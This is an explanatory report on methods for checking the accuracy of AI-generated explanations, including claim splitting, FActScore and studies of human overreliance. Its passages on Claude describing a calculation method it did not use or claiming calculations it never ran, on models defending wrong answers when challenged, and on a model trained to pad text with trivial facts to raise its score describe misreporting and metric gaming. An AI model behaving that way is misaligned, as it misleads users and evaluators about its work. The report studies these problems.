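# How to check whether AI-generated explanations are accurate

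## What it means for an explanation to be accurate

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. When people ask it why something happens or how something works, it answers with an explanation. An explanation consists of claims, which are statements that can each be judged true or false, and links, which are the causal or logical steps from some claims to others. It is accurate if its claims and links agree with the facts.

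This way of writing does not guarantee that agreement. Models are trained to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one, so a wrong explanation can read exactly like a right one. Fluent writing is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, though it sways readers, as experiments in the next section show. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company, confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would not have seen that the answers conflicted.

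Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to training and to testing. A model that cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts in some area will produce some of each, because it learns from the statistics of text. The tests that developers use then reward guessing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a one-in-five chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that remedies such as letting the model look things up are effective, but the problem persists even in state-of-the-art models. They propose changing how the leading tests are scored, which might improve future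 models but doesn't help readers check the explanations they get today.

Readers often can't tell from an answer's wording that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but overall the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The study covered only short answers from open models. A long explanation has more room for hedges, so the exact figures may not carry over.

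### A bridge collapse as a worked example

The following explanation is original to this report, and later sections apply each kind of check to it.

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Vortices shed by the wind struck the deck at its natural frequency, so the bridge resonated until the deck failed.

The first sentence is right. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (Green and Unruh) gives the same dates and roughly the same wind speed, and *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) puts the wind at about 42 miles per hour.

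The second sentence describes a mechanism that engineers reject. Vortices are the swirls of air that peel off a blunt object in a wind. A structure's natural frequency is the rate at which it swings on its own after a disturbance. Resonance, in the textbook sense, is the buildup of motion when an outside force pushes at about that rate, as when a parent pushes a child on a swing.

Many people learned the story in this form. It may have first appeared in the *New York Times* two days after the collapse, according to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015). In the early 1960s, David Halliday and Robert Resnick's physics textbooks illustrated resonance with photographs of the bridge. The best-known correction came in 1991, when the engineers K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan published an article in the *American Journal of Physics* about the textbooks' mistake. Its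 opening summary, quoted on *Mark Ketchum's Bridge Aerodynamics Page*, attributes the failure to "self-excitation" or "negative damping" and calls this fundamentally different from forced resonance.

The difference shows in the equation for a twisting deck. Write θ for the angle of twist:

$$I\ddot{\theta} + c\dot{\theta} + k\theta = F(t)$$

Here $I$ is the deck's inertia, $k$ its stiffness, $c$ the damping that drains energy from the motion, and $F(t)$ an external force. In forced resonance, $F(t)$ has its own rhythm, which happens to match the deck's. A self-excited deck can oscillate in a steady wind. As the deck twists, it changes the airflow around it, and the air pushes back in step with the motion. That push depends on how fast the deck is twisting, so it acts on the damping term and counteracts $c$. Once the wind is strong enough, the total damping falls below zero and each swing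 is larger than the last. Green and Unruh compare this with a violin string, which vibrates under the steady pull of a bow. They add that wind-tunnel tests soon after the collapse showed the damping change sign at a critical wind speed.

Vortices did play a part. Green and Unruh assign a central role to vortices that the deck's own motion created, rather than those a stationary deck would shed. The example is wrong about what drove the deck, and comparing two frequencies is enough to show this (there is also a dispute about how broadly the term "resonance" applies). Some of the checks in later sections catch the error, but others can miss it because so many respectable sources repeat it.

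### Four things that can be wrong

The most obvious fault in an explanation is a false claim. If the example had dated the collapse to December 1940, a reader could have found the error by checking one reliable source. Readers can find false claims by splitting the explanation into separate claims and comparing each with sources.

A bad link is harder to see, since every claim around it may be true. Wind blowing past a blunt deck sheds vortices, and a deck has natural frequencies, but these facts don't imply that the vortices are shed at one of those frequencies. An explanation that concludes from them that the bridge resonated has skipped the crucial step of showing that the frequencies match, and confirming both facts doesn't test that step. To test a link, a checker has to follow the reasoning step by step, or work out what the explanation predicts and compare that with measurements.

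An explanation can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a model writes that the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved up and down in the wind throughout the bridge's short life, and that on 7 November 1940 it broke up in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Both statements are true, but a reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that the bouncing grew until the deck gave way. According to Olson and his co-authors, the deck was still moving vertically until a few minutes after ten that morning, when it suddenly began to twist, and a 600-foot section of roadway fell at 11:02. A checker who only compares the model's claims with sources will miss the omitted twist. To find it, the checker needs a list of what a good explanation should include, which usually has to come from experts.

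The fourth fault is unwarranted confidence, which means stating claims more firmly than the evidence supports. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history page of the Washington State transport department, gives "torsional flutter" (self-excited twisting) as the primary explanation but adds that experts still disagree about some aspects. Green and Unruh write that federal investigators recognised the negative damping within four months, but that the investigators' report and much later work left its physical origin in the airflow unclear. An account that presents every detail of the airflow as settled therefore overstates what is known, even if each detail later proves right. To test for this fault, a checker can gather many claims that a model made with the same stated confidence and count how many are true. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the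 share of true claims, and a single explanation contains too few claims to measure it.

An explanation often has several of these faults at once. The second sentence of the bridge example states that two frequencies matched when they did not, and it bases the conclusion after "so" on that match. It also omits the twisting and includes no hedge.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers use "faithfulness" in two senses, both different from accuracy. In the first, an explanation is faithful if it agrees with a given source. Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis on automated fact-checking, points out that an explanation can be wrong because it faithfully reflects faulty evidence, or right but unfaithful because it includes material that the evidence does not contain. For example, if a model is asked to explain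 the bridge's collapse from the Halliday and Resnick passage alone, "resonance" is faithful to the passage but inaccurate, while "self-excited twisting" is accurate but unfaithful.

Marinov's experiment suggests that faithfulness scores can be weak evidence of accuracy. A small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, judged claims from supplied evidence and wrote a justification for each verdict. Marinov then scored the justifications with several automatic measures of faithfulness. On G-Eval, in which a language model grades text from 1 to 5, the average grades for justifications of right and wrong verdicts differed by only 0.13. On FactCC, a trained classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.01. The differences were small partly because of the measures, which Marinov found unreliable at catching unsupported content. But even a perfect measure of faithfulness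 would give full marks to a justification that follows misleading evidence. Comparing an explanation with its sources establishes accuracy only as far as the sources are right.

The other kind of faithfulness is agreement with the process that produced the model's answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

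Whether that description is accurate depends on what it is meant to explain. It correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95, but it is false as an account of how Claude worked out the sum. For explanations of bridges, drugs or tax law, accuracy is separate from faithfulness to the model's process. A model can explain the collapse correctly but misdescribe how it reached that explanation, or it can truthfully report that it used a wrong formula. When a model explains its own behaviour, accuracy and faithfulness coincide, because the facts at issue are facts about the model.

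An explanation is plausible if it seems right to a reader, even if it doesn't match the facts, the model's process or a source. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation and gave a result, but Anthropic, using its own tools, found no evidence of the calculation. If the result is also wrong, the explanation matches neither the facts nor the process, and it has no source to match, yet it still looks like a worked solution. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats plausibility and faithfulness to the model as separate dimensions of quality, and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person achieve their goal.

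*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the step-by-step reasoning many models write before they answer works as the model's memory between steps, and that readers should not take it for a description of the computation. The paper compares this text to the output of a program that computes each Catalan number from the earlier ones. The program writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the way to 42. It needs those numbers, but few people would accept them as an explanation of how it reached 42, because they don't include the rule. Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. For the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. Written reasoning can evidently match the computation, but a reader cannot tell from the text when it does.

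### Scoring the checkers

Every checking method makes mistakes, so researchers also test the verifiers, which are the people or programs that give verdicts on claims or reasoning steps. They test a verifier on claims that already have reference labels, which are verdicts the researchers treat as correct. Suppose the test contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the verifier has to flag the false ones.

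| | Flagged as false | Passed as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True claims | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the false claims that the verifier caught: 15 of 20, or 75%. A stricter verifier flags more claims, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. F1 combines the two into one number:

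$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

This formula, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A verifier that flags all 100 claims has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but their F1 is 33%.

The share of correct verdicts can mislead when most claims are true. The verifier in the table is right 85 times out of 100, but a program that passes every claim is right 80 times and catches no errors. Precision, recall and F1 also depend on whether the task is to find false claims or true ones. If it is to find true claims, the same verifier has a precision of 70 out of 75, a recall of 70 out of 80, and an F1 of 0.90. Some researchers report macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, which is about 0.78 here.

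Precision and recall can describe explanations as well as verifiers. Factual precision is the share of an explanation's claims that sources support. Factual recall is the share of necessary facts that the explanation includes. The account of the collapse that leaves out the twisting has perfect factual precision but poor factual recall.

Any errors in the reference labels affect all of these scores, and the labels can be wrong even when the people assigning them agree. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters independently marked the same 120 answers as correct, incorrect or abstained, and agreed on 92.5% of them. But both had been marking requests for clarification as incorrect, against the study's written rules. A later review changed 247 labels.

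## How well readers spot wrong explanations

The simplest way to check an explanation is to read it and decide whether it makes sense. Researchers have tested how well this works by showing people right and wrong answers from an AI system and recording which ones they accept. Most of these experiments compare people who see only the answers with people who also see explanations. Seeing an explanation more often leads people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, than it helps them accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

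Researchers call following an AI's answer reliance, and following a wrong one overreliance. Measuring reliance alone doesn't show whether people end up with better or worse answers, and the experiments have much clearer results for reliance than for accuracy.

### Explanations make wrong answers more acceptable too

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose text the researchers had generated in mid-2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some responses were just a one-sentence answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable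 sources, or both. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

An explanation without sources raised participants' agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4.6. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings were practically no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it added an explanation.

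The differences between the table's columns are more informative than the levels, because Kim and colleagues assigned the types of response to questions at random. The levels don't estimate how often people are fooled in daily life. The researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, which is why participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. The researchers also got the wrong explanations by asking the model why the wrong answer was correct.

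*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) suggests that a model's arguments can sway readers even on matters of everyday knowledge. The study collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were, and the ratings shifted when people also read model-written arguments for or against an answer.

Explanations affect readers' confidence as well as their choices. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence people had in those answers after reading its explanations. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

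In *The Persuasion Paradox* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a three-by-three grid is missing. Participants first solved each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 or a heatmap of the image. They could change their choice after each step. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore raised confidence without improving accuracy. The sample is small, and the averages combine the results for text and heatmaps.

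### Higher reliance does not always mean lower accuracy

If an AI is usually right, people who follow it more often can do better on average even though they also accept more of its mistakes. The figures from Kim and colleagues show how this works. Suppose that the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases. Adding an explanation then changes readers' accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$\Delta = 11.0\,a - 4.6\,(1 - a)$$

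The first term is the gain from accepting more right answers, and the second is the loss from accepting more wrong ones. The total is positive whenever $a$ is above about 0.29, though this break-even point would be different for other questions and other readers. In the experiment, which people often cite as a warning about explanations, $a$ was 0.5, and readers' average accuracy rose from 44.5% with answers alone to 47.7% with explanations.

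In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income, using a short table of facts about the individual. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that the model had been prompted to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers had registered in advance that they expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = .44, where values below .05 conventionally count as significant). People did follow the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive style raised reliance less, perhaps because readers noticed the overselling.

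GPT-4o was right about two thirds to three quarters of the time on these tasks, so if people had followed it slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy should have risen slightly. Marusich and colleagues examined why it didn't and found that reliance on wrong predictions had grown as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. When participants saw only the prediction, they were fairly good at sensing when to ignore it, and the explanations seem to have weakened that ability. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the finding is tentative and needs to be tested in another experiment.

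A field experiment had a similar result. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects, had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health challenge (72 experts and 156 community volunteers, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*). Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed the 3,002 decisions in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. Screeners with AI were more likely to side with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the people working alone, but adding written reasons to the recommendation did not improve decisions further.

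A newer version of the study is less favorable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that AI recommendations improved decisions when given without reasons, but not when given with them. Screeners who saw the reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. "Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with the panel, which was itself forecasting which young projects had promise.

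The clearest harm comes from medicine. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which people diagnosed skin lesions from images. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay participants' accuracy by 14.6%, and the answer with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. So whether such explanations help lay people on balance again depends on how often the AI is right, and someone with a worrying mole can't tell whether it is right about theirs. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found the explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

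People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked participants to estimate quantities before and after seeing a model's advice, which was good about as often as it was poor. Their average error after the advice was 47.0%. It would have been 29.0% if each person had always chosen the more accurate estimate, their own or the model's. Some of that gap came from trusting bad advice and some from dismissing good advice, so a general warning to distrust AI would close only part of it.

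The evidence that explanations raise reliance is fairly strong. They did so among online volunteers answering trivia, people predicting exam results and screeners doing real work, although the effect was weak for one of the three styles that Marusich and colleagues tested. There is no comparable evidence that explanations generally lower accuracy. They raised it, lowered it or left it unchanged, depending on the task, the reader and the share of wrong answers.

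### Sources, contradictions and confidence figures

Sources were the only feature Kim and colleagues varied that both increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement with Theta from 67.2% to 73.4% when it was right and lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation as well raised agreement with wrong answers to 76.9%, almost as high as for the bare answer.

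Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were. Those who clicked were still usually wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, adding links to a bare answer also raised participants' average confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Links are useful to readers who open them, but for other readers they may mainly make an answer look better supported.

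Participants also agreed less often with wrong explanations that contradicted themselves. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, each in under 180 words. One was for the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

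Readers can't count on finding a contradiction, either. Nine of the twelve wrong explanations were consistent, and newer models may well contradict themselves less often while still making mistakes. Every experiment with a named model used one that newer models have since surpassed: GPT-4 for MIT Solve, GPT-4o for Kim and for Marusich, and Claude 3.7 for the visual puzzles. Marusich and colleagues had more recent models write explanations from the same prompts and, after comparing the texts, did not expect readers to respond very differently. They did not repeat the experiment with people, so this is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

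Showing how sure the model is can also help readers. In a second puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten puzzles. In the four groups with AI support, the AI answered six puzzles correctly and four incorrectly. People who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation replaced 16.2% of the wrong answers with the correct one (13 of 80), while people who saw it with probabilities replaced 37.5% (30 of 80).

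This argument for replacing explanations with numbers is weaker than it looks. The first version of the paper reports that recovery differed across conditions (p < .001), but it gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy (50.55). The same repetition occurs in its later study of logic questions (22.30). A revised version reports p = .055 for the difference in recovery, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. Its new title, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making: Different Strategies for Different Tasks*, drops the word "paradox" and emphasizes differences between tasks.

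The two groups also differed in more than whether they saw an explanation or a confidence figure. The probability group saw a figure for every possible answer, so a participant who doubted the AI's choice could see which answer came second. That is a strong hint in a puzzle that people solved unaided only about a quarter of the time. The figures came from a specialised image model, and the explanations came from Claude.

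Confidence figures are useful only to the extent that they are higher for the model's right answers than for its wrong ones. In the logic questions, the language model usually assigned a very high probability to its choice whether or not it was correct, and people who saw the probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, about the same as the 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. When Steyvers and colleagues instead changed the wording of explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without such changes, the wording is a poor guide, as Sadi and colleagues found in their study of hedges in short answers.

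Many readers who doubt an answer ask the model again, but an independent check has to come from outside the conversation. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. Participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only 8. The sample is far too small to be conclusive, but the result fits what Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, reports about 72 management consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers.

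### When reading an explanation does help

The best result for explanations comes from the same paper as one of the worst. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a short passage or what would weaken an argument. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5%, well above the AI's own score. People with explanations did better both when the AI was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%), so here the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

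The difference is probably due to how much effort checking takes. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page. Working out the answer is hard, but a reader given a step-by-step argument can compare each step with the passage and notice one that doesn't follow. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point in terms of memory, saying that the explanation frees readers to check an argument instead of reconstructing it. In the visual puzzles, readers had to turn sentences about shapes back into pictures before they could check anything, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

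The same idea fits the other experiments. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues had little to check, because an explanation of why a student probably passed a course can't show that the student did pass. A lay person who reads that a lesion has an irregular border can't easily judge whether it is irregular in the relevant sense, but a doctor can. According to Digital Health Insights, physicians in the skin study resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. It also reports that explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, but did not make their diagnoses significantly better than the AI's answer alone did. Readers could refute the Brazil explanation with a single division, and they agreed less with the three self-contradictory explanations, taken together, than with the consistent wrong ones.

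Still, the experiments didn't test this account directly, since none of them varied only the effort of checking. It also doesn't explain why LSAT participants who saw explanations by human experts got only 55.5% of the questions right, when those explanations should have been just as easy to compare with the passage. Perhaps the experts wrote more tersely, or groups of 20 people are too small for such comparisons. The study also had no group working without AI, so we don't know how much of the 72.5% people would have managed alone.

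The example about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is hard to check by reading because its dates and wind speed are correct and it doesn't contradict itself. It wrongly treats two frequencies as equal but gives neither. If it had given both, a reader with no engineering knowledge could have compared them, as with the two populations. Instead, the reader must trust the claim or find the numbers elsewhere. Clicking on a source might not help, because it could easily be a textbook with the same error.

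## Splitting an explanation into claims

Most checking methods begin with decomposition, which means splitting an explanation into claims and checking each one separately. This is necessary because a single sentence can contain several claims. The opening sentence of the bridge explanation, for example, contains two dates and a wind speed, and an outside source could confirm one of them and contradict another.

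Whole sentences are too large to check as single claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT and found that the average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Most later methods are modeled on theirs, FActScore.

Split in this way, the bridge explanation has five claims.

| Claim | Verdict |
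|---|---|
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in July 1940. | Supported |
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940. | Supported |
| The wind was about 40 miles per hour when the bridge collapsed. | Supported |
| Vortices shed by the wind struck the bridge's deck at its natural frequency. | Refuted |
| Resonance caused the bridge's deck to fail. | Refuted |

These verdicts rest on the engineering literature, not on the old physics textbooks.

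The last claim keeps the causal link that "so" expresses in the original. A program could just as easily have split it into two claims, "The bridge resonated" and "The deck failed". The deck did fail, so four of six claims would be supported instead of three of five, but none would include the reason the bridge fell.

### What goes wrong at each step

Language models now do most of the splitting. A program cuts the text into sentences and gives a model each sentence, some of the surrounding text, and an instruction to write a list of short statements.

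Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence contains one claim about each state, but a program could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

Methods differ greatly in how many claims they extract from the same text. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, while DyDecomp, a method that learns when to split at all, produced 1.7. Human raters found that FActScore's lists covered nearly everything but almost always contained overlapping claims, and some entries were as empty as "12 Feb. 2025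 is a date". Splitting too little is worse because it can let errors through. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, a verifier using DyDecomp's claims recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, probably because the false details were hidden inside larger statements.

A model can also change a claim while extracting it. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a splitter may turn a false statement into a true one, so the text gets credit for a fact it never contained. For example, a model that has learned the engineers' account of the bridge might correct an explanation's error by writing that the deck's own motion created the vortices, and no one would check the original claim. To prevent this, *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tells the model to copy claims word for word. But an exact copy also keeps words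 such as "it" and "the deck", which mean little outside the original paragraph.

The next step is to replace those words. In SAFE, a method Wei and colleagues published in 2024, a model does this in a separate stage, replacing pronouns and partial names with full names. But a claim can lose its context even when every name is complete. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might show that Smith opposes regulation in health care, and the checker would then reject a true statement.

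One study tested whether extracted claims were missing important context by writing a second version of each claim with all the context restored, then searching for evidence on both. For each of four extraction methods, about a fifth of the claims either got a different verdict once the context was restored or had evidence that did not support the full version. One of the study's examples is "Miller has been described as an architect", from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. A search could support this claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

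A similar mix-up can occur in the explanation itself. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a biography of Dick Hanley that combines facts about an American football figure with facts about a swimmer of the same name. Every claim is true of one Hanley or the other, so a checker who judges each claim separately can approve the biography even though, as a whole, it describes no real person.

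Some sentences can be read in two ways, and the context doesn't show which is meant. In "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have seen both advances or only one. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, sets such sentences aside instead of choosing a reading. When run with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it set aside 3.2% of sentences for this reason. Any clear, checkable claims in those sentences also go unchecked.

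The program then has to drop whatever cannot be true or false, such as advice or a remark that the collapse was a tragic lesson. FActScore and SAFE try to check every claim they extract. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue in *VERISCORE* that this makes both methods unsuitable for most kinds of writing, because most texts mix checkable and uncheckable content. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, includes the details of time and place needed to identify it, and can be compared with reliable sources.

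VeriScore goes too far in the other direction, according to Metropolitansky and Larson's tests on 396 Copilot answers. Three people, including one of the researchers, labelled the sentences as checkable or not, and a language model judged whether the extracted claims followed from the text. DnD, in the last row, is a 2024 method that splits a sentence and adds context in a single step.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable sentences kept | Uncheckable sentences dropped |
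|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences that contained something to check, and an error in a skipped sentence can't lower the score. Claimify had the best balance, but its developers designed the comparison. SAFE and DnD also had no instructions for sentences without factual claims, which explains much of the results in the last column.

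The last step is to remove duplicates. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, treat two claims as duplicates if one implies the other, and keep only one. The program should keep the more detailed claim. For example, "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot." If the program keeps only the second claim, the checker will never look up the mission or the year.

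The same method can produce different lists of claims when run twice on the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same texts and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. Anyone relying on a small difference in score between two explanations should first check how much the score of one explanation changes between runs.

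### Turning the list into a score

FActScore is the share of a text's claims that a chosen source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

$y$ is the text, $A_y$ is the list of its claims, $|A_y|$ is the number of claims, and $C$ is the source. The term in the sum equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, so $f(y)$ is the text's factual precision measured against one source. Min and colleagues score a model by averaging $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions.

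The bridge explanation scores 3/5, or 0.6, even though both of its claims about why the bridge collapsed are wrong. The three supported claims cover only when the collapse happened and how hard the wind was blowing.

Min and colleagues state that their formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that statements in the source don't conflict or overlap. They chose biographies as their texts and Wikipedia as their source because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. Explanations often don't meet them. In the bridge example, the formula gives the opening date as much weight as the cause of the collapse, although the cause matters more. Textbooks and engineering papers contradict each other, and specialists still disagree about how broadly the word "resonance" applies.

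People produced the first scores, at about $4 per biography. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues then built automatic versions, but the scores vary widely with the choice of program. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rescored biographies by ten models, using only open models for the splitting and checking. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% in two of the original automatic versions. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, apart from the top two swapping places in one version. FActScore is therefore useful for comparing texts scored by the same program, but a score of 70% doesn't establish that 70% of a text is true.

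### Padding a score with trivial facts

Suppose the bridge explanation also included ten obvious true claims, such as that the bridge was in the United States, crossed water, and had a deck. The score would rise to 13/15, or 0.87, even though the mechanism would still be wrong.

Jiang and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn this. They trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat easy facts scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, reached 82.2% after training on obvious statements.

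Their remedy, Core, filters the list of claims before the checking starts. It begins with a set of generic statements $H$ that are true of almost any subject of the same kind (for a biography, that the person exists or is a person). Each claim $c$ then gets a weight:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

$P(c \mid H)$ is the probability that the claim is true given only the generic statements. A claim that is almost certain given those statements has a weight near zero. Core leaves out claims that the generic statements already imply. From the rest, it selects the set with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. With the filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%.

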